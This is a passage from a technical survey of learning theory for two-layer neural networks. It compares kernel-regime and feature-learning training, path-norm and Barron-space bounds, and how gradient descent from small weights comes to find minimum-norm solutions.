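So having more weights than examples was not enough to produce kernel-like behaviour. The change came between m ≈ n/(d + 1), where there are as many weights as examples, and m ≈ n, where there are as many neurons as examples. Ma and colleagues judged by eye which type of behaviour each run showed, and they describe the boundary as fuzzy.

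They also measured the ℓ1 path norm after training with 100 examples and 10 inputs. The path norm and the test error both rose steeply from about 9 neurons to a peak near 100, where m = n. They attribute the peak to the first phase of training, when the network follows the random feature model, which performs extremely badly when m = n. For wider networks, the test error approached that of the random feature model.

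This is evidence that unpenalised gradient descent can keep the path norm low at moderate width, at least for targets made of few neurons. It does not show that the low path norm causes the good predictions, because the experiments varied the width and not the norm.

Ma and colleagues repeated some experiments with a factor of 1/m in front of the sum. Nearly all the neurons then moved and contributed, and the test error hardly deteriorated even in very wide networks. This factor is equivalent to a different starting point, because

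(1/m) Σ_k a_k max(0, w_k·x) = Σ_k (a_k/√m) max(0, (w_k/√m)·x).

Adding the factor is the same as dividing the starting weights of both layers by √m, apart from a change in training speed. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a hidden vector that would otherwise start with length 1 would start with length 0.01, so a much smaller movement is enough to turn it.

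## What learned features add, and what the kernel results leave undecided

The lower bound for very wide networks applies to training that barely moves the hidden vectors. A single neuron, max(0, w*·x) with ‖w*‖₁ = 1, is the simplest target on which a network benefits from moving them. It has Barron norm 1 but infinite norm in the function space of a kernel with uniformly distributed hidden vectors.

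### One neuron as the target

The norm is infinite because a kernel method has to build the neuron out of others that point in different directions. Suppose the hidden vectors are uniform on the unit sphere, and the method averages the neurons in a cap within 10 degrees of w*. If the cap covers a fraction p of the sphere, each of these neurons needs an output weight of about 1/p. The RKHS norm is the root-mean-square weight over the whole sphere, √(p × 1/p²) = 1/√p, which is about 11 with 3 inputs and 7,300 with 10. Narrowing the cap to 5 degrees improves the approximation but, with 10 inputs, multiplies the norm by about 23. An exact copy of the neuron would need a cap of zero width, and the norm grows without limit as the cap shrinks towards that.

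This fits the error rates that E and colleagues measured on this target, which worsened sharply with dimension for kernel ridge regression but changed little for the path-norm-penalised network. Both methods had a penalty, so the experiment compares adaptable features with fixed ones and does not show how an unpenalised network would do. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, trained 1,500 neurons on the same kind of target without a penalty, with a factor of 1/m in front of the sum. The network's risk fell roughly as t^(−2) with training time t, at a similar rate in every dimension they tried, while the random feature model's risk fell more slowly as the dimension grew. Every run used 10,000 examples, so these rates do not show how much data each method needs.

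An infinite RKHS norm does not by itself prove that a kernel method learns slowly. The norm appears in an upper bound on the error, and an infinite upper bound is compatible with any error, so proving slow learning requires a lower bound.

### Two informative coordinates among many

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters*, proved such a bound for a simple classification problem in which only the first two of d coordinates carry information about the label. These two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1, each with probability 1/4. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four neurons reproduce the label exactly:

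max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

Their ℓ2 path norm is 4, whatever the dimension.

Wei and colleagues analyse a network that minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), with very small weight decay. The logistic loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so it has no minimum without a penalty once the network classifies every example correctly. The penalty makes the minimiser balance a large margin against large weights. The margin is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) on the training set when the vector of all weights has norm 1. At any given weight norm, a larger margin makes the loss exponentially smaller, so the minimiser's margin approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero.

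Because weight decay is equivalent to an ℓ2 path-norm penalty, the network with the largest margin is the one with the smallest ℓ2 path norm among those with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 on every example. The four-neuron network meets this condition, so the smallest path norm is at most 4. Since the inputs have length √(d − 1), the Rademacher bound then limits the probability of a wrong label to order √(d/n). A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough for any fixed accuracy.

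Learning with the network's neural tangent kernel k takes far more examples. With fewer than a constant times d² examples, every predictor of the form Σ_i β_i k(x_i, x) mislabels at least a constant fraction of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − d^(−5) over the sample. Since this holds for all coefficients β_i, neither early stopping nor a penalty on the kernel method would help. The result also holds for every ratio between the starting scales of the two layers.

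A simplified kernel, (x·x′)², shows where d² comes from. Write x·x_i = s + N, where s is the contribution of the two informative coordinates and N is a sum of d − 2 random signs. If x and x_i have the same label, s is 1 or −1, and 0 otherwise. In the prediction Σ_i y_i (x·x_i)², the s² terms add up to about n/2 in favour of the correct label. Each N² term fluctuates by about d and enters with a random sign, so together they add noise of about d√n. The signal exceeds the noise only once n is of order d². Leaving out constants, 1,000 input coordinates would require a million examples with this kernel but a thousand with the penalised network, whose neurons can point along the informative coordinates alone.

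### Reaching the penalised optimum

The upper bound assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient flow does so for infinitely wide networks. Their algorithm continually replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with new ones pointing in random directions, while gradient flow moves the rest. The penalised loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, so away from the minimum, either gradient flow lowers the loss substantially or there is a direction in which a new neuron would lower it. A few of the random replacements land near that direction and grow exponentially, because each layer's weights speed up the growth of the other's. The algorithm comes within ε of the minimum in a time of order d²/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors and the problem's other parameters.

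The theorem depends on infinite width. It sets σ exponentially small in d, and a random direction has an exponentially small chance of landing near a useful one. An infinitely wide network still contains neurons near useful directions, and exponential growth can make up for their scarcity in time roughly proportional to d. A finite network could need exponentially many neurons to contain even one. The theorem also assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

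*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) calls both this method and direct global minimisation computationally intractable. The theorem therefore shows that the penalised loss has no insurmountable barrier at infinite width, which is much weaker than a guarantee for a network trainable in practice.

### What the separation implies about training without a penalty

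The theorem rules out kernel-like gradient descent as a full explanation of why networks generalise, because a network can learn some problems from about d examples while its own kernel needs at least about d². Parhi and Nowak's lower bound for linear methods supports the same conclusion for regression.

Wei and colleagues compare a penalised network with a kernel method, so both the features and the penalty differ. Their lower bound also covers penalised kernel methods, so the kernel method's disadvantage comes from its fixed features. The proof uses the penalty to identify a network with good features, but another training procedure might find similar features without it. The result therefore does not show that unpenalised gradient descent fails outside the kernel regime.

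Their experiment also leaves this possibility open. They trained networks on 200 examples with 20 inputs, labelled by a network with 10 hidden neurons, and found that weight decay improved both the margin and the test accuracy. But they drew every starting weight from a standard normal distribution. Without the penalty, few neurons changed the set of examples on which they were active, and the researchers conclude that this network was learning in the kernel regime. The experiment shows that a penalty can move a network out of that regime, but it includes no run from small weights, where the network might have left the regime without a penalty.

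Glasgow's theorem covers that case for almost the same problem. If we rotate Wei and colleagues' two informative coordinates by 45 degrees and rescale them, every coordinate is a random sign and the label is −x₁x₂, which is the XOR problem. Glasgow trains both layers of a ReLU network together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from small weights and with no penalty. The population loss tends to zero as d grows, with a number of examples of order d times a power of ln d and a width that grows only as a power of ln d.

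Training has two phases. At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so each neuron evolves almost independently. In many neurons, the part of the hidden vector along an informative direction grows exponentially. Once this part dominates, the neuron's output weight also becomes large, and each layer accelerates the other's growth. These neurons outgrow the ones that have learned mostly noise, so only a small fraction of the neurons need to learn the informative directions. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) studies the same problem with Gaussian inputs, again with both layers trained at once.

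So a penalty is unnecessary for learning these features with close to the fewest possible examples. However, Glasgow's algorithm draws a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. The theorem does not determine which of the many perfect fits to a fixed training set gradient descent would find.

### When the target lies outside Barron space

Training can be slow even when the hidden vectors are free to move. Wojtowytsch and E analysed gradient flow with the 1/m factor of mean-field scaling. They proved that for some targets with Lipschitz constant 1 (the output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs), the population risk cannot fall faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)), where t is training time and d is the input dimension. The bound applies at every width and with any number of examples. At that rate, reducing the risk tenfold takes about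 100 times as much training time when d = 10, and about 3 × 10²⁴ times as much when d = 100.

The proof combines a limit on how fast the path norm grows with a limit on what networks of a given path norm can express. Under gradient flow, the root-mean-square size of the weights grows no faster than the square root of the rate at which the training risk falls. The risk can fall by at most its initial value, so the mean squared weight, and with it the path norm, grows more slowly than t. Some Lipschitz functions are about Q^(−2/(d−2)) away from every network with path norm Q. Substituting t for Q and squaring the distance gives the rate.

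These hard targets lie outside Barron space, so the guarantee for penalised networks does not cover them either. A path-norm penalty would not remove the obstacle, because approximating such a target requires a large path norm. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) extends the result to targets with r continuous derivatives. For r below d/2, the exponent becomes 4r/(d − 2r). With d = 100 inputs, it rises from 0.04 for one derivative to 0.5 for ten, so smoothness helps, but training is fast only when the target is very smooth.

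Wojtowytsch and E's experiments favour unpenalised training on targets inside Barron space. They trained a network of 1,500 neurons on 20,000 examples of two targets. The first, which belongs to Barron space, is the difference between the distances from x to two fixed points. The risk on this target fell at nearly the same rate in every dimension tested, at least as fast as t^(−1.5), and the network's norm levelled off after a short initial phase. The second target, a difference between two maxima over the coordinates, lies outside Barron space, and training on it was slower in higher dimensions. With 250 input dimensions and only 4,000 examples, the training risk on the second target fell quickly while the population risk rose.

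The theorem establishes slow training for target functions outside Barron space, but experiments have shown fast training inside it only for particular functions.

### An advantage under every input distribution

The separations for single neurons and for XOR assume a particular distribution of inputs. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked in 2026 whether learned features could still have an advantage if training had to succeed under every distribution. They measured the power of fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features with which linear classifiers can reproduce every function in a class. They asked whether every natural gradient-based method that learns a class under all distributions must have a running time at least proportional to the class's dimension complexity.

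*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that the answer is no. Each input consists of q blocks of q² bits, so d = q³. Each block has a rule that requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0. The label is +1 if at least one block satisfies its rule, and −1 otherwise. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) had used this class of functions to answer a related question about algorithms that receive only estimated averages over the data. The class has dimension complexity at least 2^(cq) for some positive constant c.

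Barzilai's network has two layers of weights, and each ReLU neuron receives one block together with the negation of every bit. Training has two stages:

1. The algorithm takes a single step on the hidden layer. For each example and each neuron, it adds separate Gaussian noise to the neuron's bias when computing the gradient. Every hidden weight with a non-zero gradient then moves by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
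2. The algorithm freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent, which is a convex problem. It keeps the output weights inside a ball of fixed radius and returns their average over the run.

The noise makes the useful features possible. In a few neurons, it happens to switch the ReLU on for a small set of positive examples and off for the rest of the batch. The step then raises the weight of every bit value that occurs in this set, so the neuron in effect counts the bit values in a new input that never occurred in the set. If every example in the set satisfied a block's rule, any input that breaks the rule contains at least one of these unseen values. For a suitable set, inputs that satisfy the rule rarely contain many of them. Combinations of these neurons can therefore approximate the rule, whatever the distribution of inputs.

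For an expected error of at most ε, the running time is at most

exp(C q^(2/3) ln²(q/ε)), where C is a constant.

For large q this is far below 2^(cq), and the dimension complexity eventually exceeds any polynomial in the running time. The advantage is asymptotic, though. If all unspecified constants are 1 and ε is ignored, the bound on the running time drops below 2^q only when q reaches about 10⁸. The bound is also not polynomial in the input dimension, since q^(2/3) = d^(2/9) appears in the exponent. The comparison is slightly uneven, because dimension complexity requires an exact representation of every function, while the network may mislabel a fraction ε of inputs.

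This training differs greatly from ordinary practice. The division into blocks is built into the architecture, the hidden layer is trained for only one step, and the width must be enormous because useful neurons are rare. Barzilai leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent without injected noise can achieve a comparable separation. The second stage also explicitly limits the size of the weights by confining them to a ball. The theorem shows what gradient-trained features can do in principle, but it is not evidence that implicit regularisation is enough.

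### Targets built by composition

A kernel can also do worse than a network when the input dimension stays fixed. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, study a sawtooth function on a circle, built by applying a tent function L times. The tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each application doubles the number of teeth, so the result has 2^(L−1) peaks, yet a network with L layers of two neurons each computes it. The tangent kernel's eigenvalue at frequency k falls as 1/k², however deep the network it is derived from, so rapidly oscillating functions are hard for the kernel to learn.

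They conclude that kernel regression needs on the order of 4^L examples. The best possible method for the corresponding class of deep networks needs at most about L⁴, up to logarithms. The 4^L figure is too high because their proof takes the kernel method's worst-case squared error over functions of RKHS norm B to be of order B²/n, whereas the classical rate for this kernel on a circle is (B/n)^(2/3) at a fixed noise level. Since B is of order 2^L, kernel regression needs about 2^L examples. The gap is still exponential, but ignoring constants, 2^L exceeds L⁴ only beyond L = 16.

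A path-norm penalty on a two-layer network would not help with this target. The sawtooth has about 2^L bends, and its slope changes by 2^(L+1) at each, so its two-layer path norm is at least about 2 × 4^L. Only deep networks can represent it compactly, but in Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments, no gradient descent run recovered the sawtooth once L was about 5 or more. Every configuration they tried ended with a test error near 1/12, the error of always predicting the mean.

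On smooth targets, such as cosines of low frequency, kernel regression did about as well as a wide two-layer network with few examples and better with many. But on a sparse parity, the product of 4 out of 30 random-sign coordinates, the kernel method did no better than a constant prediction with 10,000 examples, while a two-layer network of 512 neurons reached a squared error of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The network was trained with a small amount of weight decay, so this experiment, too, shows the value of learned features without isolating the effect of implicit regularisation.

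Gradient descent also fails to learn parities over many coordinates. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) states that it cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps, and shows that such difficulty can arise even without bad local minima. Yet a two-layer ReLU network can compute the parity of d signs from their sum, with one bend for each possible value and an ℓ1 path norm of order d². By the a priori theorem, minimising the penalised risk would therefore be enough to learn any parity from about d⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Adding the penalty does not guide gradient descent to that minimiser, because the penalty's gradient depends only on the weights, not on which coordinates determine the label.

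## When gradient descent from small weights finds a minimum-norm network

Small starting weights let gradient descent find useful features, but many networks can still fit the same training set perfectly. For some models, theorists have proved which of these networks training finds without a penalty. In the cases below, it finds the one with the smallest path norm, or one whose path norm is within a constant factor of the smallest.

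### Diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, each hidden neuron receives a single input coordinate and applies no ReLU. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a version with two neurons per coordinate, whose incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. It computes

f(x) = Σ_i b_i x_i, with b_i = u_i² − v_i².

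The network can express only linear functions, so it differs from ordinary linear regression only in the route training takes through the coefficients. The two neurons for coordinate i contribute u_i² + v_i² to the path norm. For a given b_i, this sum is smallest when u_i or v_i is zero, where it equals |b_i|. The perfect fit with the smallest path norm is therefore the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, Σ_i |b_i|.

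Take a single training example, x = (2, 1) with label 2, which the network fits whenever 2b₁ + b₂ = 2. Start every u_i and v_i at α, so that the output starts at zero. Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, to the error and to x_i, so

u_i = α e^(z x_i), v_i = α e^(−z x_i) and b_i = 2α² sinh(2z x_i),

where z grows until the network fits the label.

If α is large, a small z is enough. The function sinh is almost linear there, so b stays proportional to x and ends at (0.8, 0.4), the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. If α is small, z must become large, and both coefficients grow exponentially, b₁ at twice the rate of b₂. While b₁ grows from about α² to about 1, b₂ grows only from about α² to about α. As α tends to zero, the fit therefore tends to (1, 0), which has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

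| Starting weight α | Fit (b₁, b₂) | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.20 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.39) | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | (0.87, 0.25) | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.10) | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 1.005 |
| tending to 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result. Whenever training reaches a perfect fit, that fit minimises

Σ_i q(b_i/α²), where q(z) is the integral of arcsinh(s/2) from 0 to z,

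among all perfect fits. Near zero, q behaves like a multiple of z², which gives the ℓ2 norm. For large z it behaves like |z| ln|z|, which gives the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks. So in this model an explicit penalty reproduces the implicit bias at every starting scale, but that penalty is the path norm only in the limit of vanishing weights. Unequal starting weights change the large-α limit but not the small-α one.

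The difference between the two limits matters most when few coordinates affect the label. If only r of the d coordinates do, and the inputs are Gaussian, the ℓ1 fit needs on the order of r ln d examples to predict well, while the ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. With 5 relevant coordinates out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, the ℓ1 fit needs about 35 examples and the ℓ2 fit needs about 1,000.

Even a small change of norm can ruin the predictions. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) consider n noiseless examples with d coordinates, where d is much larger than n, and a target with about n/(2 ln(d/n)) non-zero coefficients, all equal to 1 or −1. They construct a family of norms that stay within a factor of order √ln(d/n) of the ℓ1 norm. As a parameter passes a threshold, the error of the minimum-norm solution jumps from zero to the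 error of predicting zero everywhere, although the solution still fits every example. A solution can therefore fit the data perfectly, have an ℓ1 norm within a slowly growing factor of the smallest possible, and still predict no better than zero everywhere.

### How small the weights must start

The fit comes close to the ℓ2 solution when the starting weights are only polynomially large. But to bring the ℓ1 norm within a fraction ε of its minimum B, the guarantee of Woodworth and colleagues requires an exponentially small α, below about e^(−d/(εB)). With d = 100 coordinates, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, too small to store in standard double precision.

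Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, replaced this with matching upper and lower bounds on the distance to the ℓ1 solution, assuming that solution is unique. For starting weights of size α, the distance shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ϱ)). The constant ϱ lies between 0 and 1, depends on the data, and measures how close another fit comes to tying with the ℓ1 solution. Moving away from the solution while preserving the fit makes the coefficients that were zero add to the ℓ1 norm, and the other coefficients can offset at most a fraction ϱ of that increase.

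In the example, raising b₂ by 1 lets b₁ fall by 1/2, so ϱ = 1/2 and the distance is proportional to α, as the table shows. Reducing the distance tenfold requires starting weights 10 times smaller when ϱ = 1/2, 10⁵ times smaller when ϱ = 0.9, and 10⁵⁰ times smaller when ϱ = 0.99. In experiments with noisy labels, Matt and Stöger found ϱ very close to 1, so realistic starting weights may leave a two-layer diagonal network far from the ℓ1 solution.

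This problem disappears with three or more layers, where the distance shrinks in proportion to the product of the starting weights along a path, whatever the value of ϱ. If that product is 0.0001 in the example, b₂ ends at about 0.01 with two layers and 0.0007 with three.

### The route to the fit

The connection with the ℓ1 norm extends to the whole of training. The lasso, a standard method of sparse regression, minimises the squared loss plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that the time-averaged coefficients of a diagonal linear network follow the lasso's solutions as the penalty weakens. If the coefficients b start at a size of order ε and time is measured as s = 2t/ln(1/ε), then in the limit as ε tends to zero, the average of b up to time s minimises the squared loss plus (1/s) Σ_i |b_i|. The theorem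 requires that each coefficient of the lasso solution, multiplied by s, never reverses direction as s grows.

In the example with loss ½(2b₁ + b₂ − 2)², b₁ stays near zero until s = 1/4, then jumps to 1. Its average up to a later s is therefore 1 − 1/(4s), which is the lasso solution for the penalty 1/s. The averaging matters because the lasso coefficient rises gradually as the penalty falls, whereas stopping this run early gives only b₁ ≈ 0 or b₁ ≈ 1.

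Berthier generated 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples, and 76 per cent met the condition. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees only an approximate match. In the runs he plots, the averaged coefficients came within 4 per cent of the lasso's minimum value.

### Classification

The logistic loss has no minimum once a network classifies every training example correctly, so the weights grow without limit if training has no penalty. The direction of the weight vector (the vector divided by its length) can still converge, and it alone determines which class the network assigns to an input.

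The direction of the weights tends towards one with a large margin because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−y f(x)). If y f(x) is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first example's scaling factor is about 150 times the second's. Once these values have doubled to 10 and 20, the ratio is about 22,000. Training then depends almost entirely on the examples with the smallest y f(x), and it turns the weights in a direction that raises this value relative to their norm.

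*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) describes two earlier results of this kind. Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given ℓ2 norm. Lyu and Li proved that a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks, converges in direction to a critical point of a maximum-margin problem. Because that problem is not convex, a critical point may have a much smaller margin than the best network.

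Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow on both layers of an infinitely wide two-layer network converges to the function with the largest margin for its variation norm, the ℓ2 counterpart of the Barron norm. Wei and colleagues had shown that vanishing weight decay selects the function with the largest margin for its ℓ2 path norm, which is the same function. For the logistic loss, then, this penalty does not change the final direction. This is the closest match yet proved between implicit regularisation and the path norm.

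Training avoids stopping at a worse critical point for much the same reason as Wei and colleagues' noisy gradient flow does. If neurons in an unused direction correlated better with the labels, with each example weighted by its influence on the gradient, they would grow faster than the others and eventually dominate. Training can therefore settle only on directions with the highest weighted correlation, which is the condition for the largest margin.

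The argument needs neurons near every direction at the start. If all the neurons start with the same weights, they stay identical and act as a single neuron for ever. The theorem also has three limitations:

- It assumes that the distribution of neuron directions and the relative pulls of the examples converge. Chizat and Bach leave the proof of this open.
- It requires a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU they prove a weaker version, for an infinite sample, under a regularity condition that they call "arguably too strong".
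- It gives no bound on the necessary width or training time. They obtain a rate, of order ln(t)/√t after t steps, only when the neurons keep their initial directions and change in size alone.

Gradient descent can find a minimum-norm network without starting from small weights. Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network with two inputs from weights with a standard deviation of 40. The network first approached the maximum-margin classifier of its tangent kernel, then moved to the classifier with the smallest path norm. A run that starts from large weights and ends too early would therefore stop at the kernel solution.

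If only the output layer is trained, gradient descent instead maximises the margin relative to the RKHS norm, and this affects prediction. Let R be the largest input length, and suppose that some projection onto r dimensions keeps inputs of opposite classes at least Δ apart. When both layers are trained, Chizat and Bach bound the network's error by a term of order (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n, apart from an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. For the kernel classifier, they prove the bound only with r = d. If two of 15 coordinates separate the classes, the exponent is 2.5 for the network and 9 for the kernel classifier. In experiments on such data with 1,000 ReLU neurons, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer.

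### Why neurons turn before they grow

In regression, training stops at the first perfect fit it reaches, so the result depends on the route from the starting weights. Gradient flow keeps a_k² − ‖w_k‖² constant for every neuron, where a_k is the output weight and w_k is the hidden-layer weight vector. If both start close to zero, |a_k| and ‖w_k‖ stay nearly equal throughout training. Small starting weights therefore balance the layers, as weight decay does, but balance alone does not make the path norm small.

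The direction of a neuron matters more. While the network's output is close to zero, the error on each example is simply minus its label. Write u for the direction of w_k and let

D = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, summed over the examples on which the neuron is active.

The direction u then turns at a speed of |a_k|/‖w_k‖ times the part of D perpendicular to u. This ratio is tiny when only the output weights start small, which is why the hidden vectors hardly turned in the very wide networks that E and colleagues analysed. The ratio is 1 in a balanced neuron, however small its weights are.

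The neuron's size, by contrast, grows by a constant factor per unit of time. At a growth rate of 1, it takes about 14 units of time to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1, and about 28 from 10⁻¹². The time needed to turn is the same in both cases. Neurons that start small enough therefore finish turning while their output is still negligible, which theorists call early alignment.

During this phase, a neuron with a positive output weight turns to increase Σ_i y_i max(0, u·x_i), and one with a negative output weight turns to decrease it. Whenever Bach's algorithm for infinitely wide networks adds a neuron, it searches for the direction u that maximises the absolute value of the same sum. Gradient flow searches only locally, because each neuron starts in a random direction and follows the slope of the sum from there. Neurons that are active on the same examples turn towards the same direction, so the neurons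 in a wide network soon point in only a few distinct directions.

The training loss then falls in steps. It stays almost constant until one group of neurons grows large enough to affect it, drops quickly as that group fits some of the examples, and levels off again. The neurons that are still small turn towards the remaining errors, and another group eventually grows. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The first of these saddle points is the origin, near which training begins.

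### Orthogonal inputs

Gradient descent from small weights is easiest to analyse when the training inputs are orthogonal, because fitting one example then need not affect the others. Suppose there are 32 orthogonal inputs of length 1, of which 16 have label 1 and 16 have label −1. One neuron can fit all the positive examples if its hidden vector is the sum of their inputs and its output weight is 1. This vector has length √16 = 4, so the neuron contributes 4 to the ℓ2 path norm. A second neuron, with output weight −1, fits the negative examples in the same way, which brings the total to 8. If each example had its own neuron, each neuron would contribute 1 and the total would be 32.

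Every network that fits these labels has a path norm of at least 8. A neuron's outputs on the 16 positive examples form a vector no longer than the neuron's contribution to the path norm. The neurons with positive output weights must together produce an output of at least 1 on each of these examples. Those 16 outputs form a vector of length at least 4, so these neurons contribute at least 4 to the path norm. By the same argument on the negative examples, the neurons with negative output weights also contribute at least 4.

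In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved that unpenalised gradient flow finds this optimum as the starting weights shrink to zero. The theorem excludes exact ties between the two groups of labels, but an arbitrarily small change to one label removes the tie. Neurons that are active on all the positive examples first turn towards the sum of those inputs, weighted by their labels. They then grow until they fit the positive labels, while the other neurons stay close to zero. After a plateau, the corresponding neurons fit the negative labels. If the negative labels are larger overall, the network fits them first.

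In their experiment, training ended at a function with two bends rather than the straight line one would expect. The network had 60 neurons and was trained on two examples with one-dimensional inputs, −0.5 with label −1 and 2 with label 1. With a constant coordinate appended, the inputs (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) are orthogonal. The loss left its first plateau after about 5,000 iterations and its second after about 11,000. A straight line fits both points, but its path norm is 2. The optimum for two orthogonal inputs has one neuron for each point and a path norm of 1.34, and training reached such a function.

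The theorem requires that, at the start, at least one neuron with a positive output weight is active on every positive example and at least one with a negative output weight is active on every negative example. In the problem with 32 inputs, a random neuron has a probability of 2⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000, of being the first kind, and the same probability of being the second. For a 90 per cent chance of having both kinds, the network needs about 390,000 neurons. With 500 examples of each sign, it would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ neurons. The starting weights must also be exponentially small in the number of examples, although in experiments larger weights also seemed to lead to the minimum norm.

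The condition on the neurons is necessary as well as sufficient. On orthogonal data, gradient flow can change a neuron's response to an example only while the neuron is active on that example. A neuron that starts out inactive on an example therefore stays inactive on it, so training cannot create a kind of neuron that was missing at initialisation.

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) found in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* that, on orthogonal data, training with weight decay also needs exponential width to be sure of reaching the minimum of the penalised loss. Weight decay shrinks a neuron's negative response towards zero but cannot make it positive. At moderate widths, gradient descent can therefore miss the network that a norm penalty would select in theory, with or without the penalty.

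### Moderate width

Gradient flow still gets fairly close to the minimum norm when the network has an ordinary width. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, analysed networks whose width only has to exceed a multiple of ln n, where n is the number of examples. At that width, every example is likely to have at least one active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the example's label, which is enough to fit all the labels. For the problem with 32 inputs, their bound gives at least a 99 per cent probability that every example has such a neuron when the network has 30 neurons.

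They proved that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, training becomes a sequence of jumps that one can compute without training the network:

1. Each neuron that has not yet grown points towards the weighted sum of the unfitted examples that it can help to fit, meaning those on which it is active and whose labels match the sign of its output weight.
2. The logarithm of its size rises at a rate equal to the length of that sum divided by n.
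3. The first neuron to reach an appreciable size jumps to its final value and fits all these examples at once.
4. The other neurons keep the size they have reached, turn towards the examples that remain, and continue to grow.

In a test with 6 neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs, the training loss dropped at the times that this procedure predicted.

Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign. If it were exactly half, five neurons would fit the 16 positive labels in groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. A neuron that fits k labels of size 1 contributes √k to the path norm, so these five together contribute 8.2.

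| Solution for 32 orthogonal inputs | Neurons in use | ℓ2 path norm |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per sign (the minimum) | 2 | 8 |
| Each new neuron fits half of the remainder | 10 | 16.5 |
| One neuron per example | 32 | 32 |

For larger samples, exact halving would give a norm about 2.4 times the minimum. Town and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the path norm is at most

5 (√n₊ + √n₋) max|y_i|,

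where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. If the labels are of similar size, this is within a constant factor of the minimum.

The guarantee is asymptotic, and for the 32 inputs its bound is 40, which is worse than using one neuron per example. It becomes better than that solution only beyond 50 examples. When the classes are balanced, the probability of failure falls with the number of examples n as e^(−c n^(1/8)) for some constant c, and n^(1/8) reaches 10 only at 100 million examples. The bound also does not improve with width, so it does not show how the path norm falls towards the minimum as the network approaches exponential width.

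A constant factor in the norm only changes how much data the path-norm bounds require, so a norm 2.4 times as large requires about 6 times as much data. But on orthogonal data even the minimum norm is too large for a useful bound. For balanced labels of size 1, the minimum norm is √(2n). The bound on the Rademacher complexity of networks with ℓ2 path norm Q is about 2Q/√n for inputs of length 1, so here it is about 2.8 for every n, which is larger than the labels. These theorems therefore show that gradient descent can find a nearly minimum-norm network, but not that this network predicts well.

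The results also depend heavily on the inputs being orthogonal. Boursier and colleagues can extend their proof to almost orthogonal inputs only if the inner products between them are about as small as the starting weights. Otherwise neurons can change direction again while they grow, and on some data training even stops before the network fits the labels. In 2022 they expected the minimum-norm result to hold for most other data, though not necessarily for other activations such as the leaky ReLU.

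For deeper networks, theorists have proved only parts of the process. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, show that the small weights of a deep network settle on a direction while training remains near the origin, and again near saddle points where some neurons have no incoming or outgoing weight. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle point of the same kind, with more neurons in use. They have not proved that this continues throughout training, or that the final network has a small norm.

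### A penalty that includes the starting point

In diagonal linear networks, an explicit penalty reproduces the implicit bias at every starting scale. In *On the Effect of Initialization*, Neumayer, Chizat and Unser (2024) propose a counterpart for two-layer ReLU networks of infinite width. They penalise how far the weights move from their starting values instead of the size of the weights. The penalty for a function is the smallest mean squared distance the neurons must move to express it, multiplied by 1 + α², where α is the scale of the starting weights.

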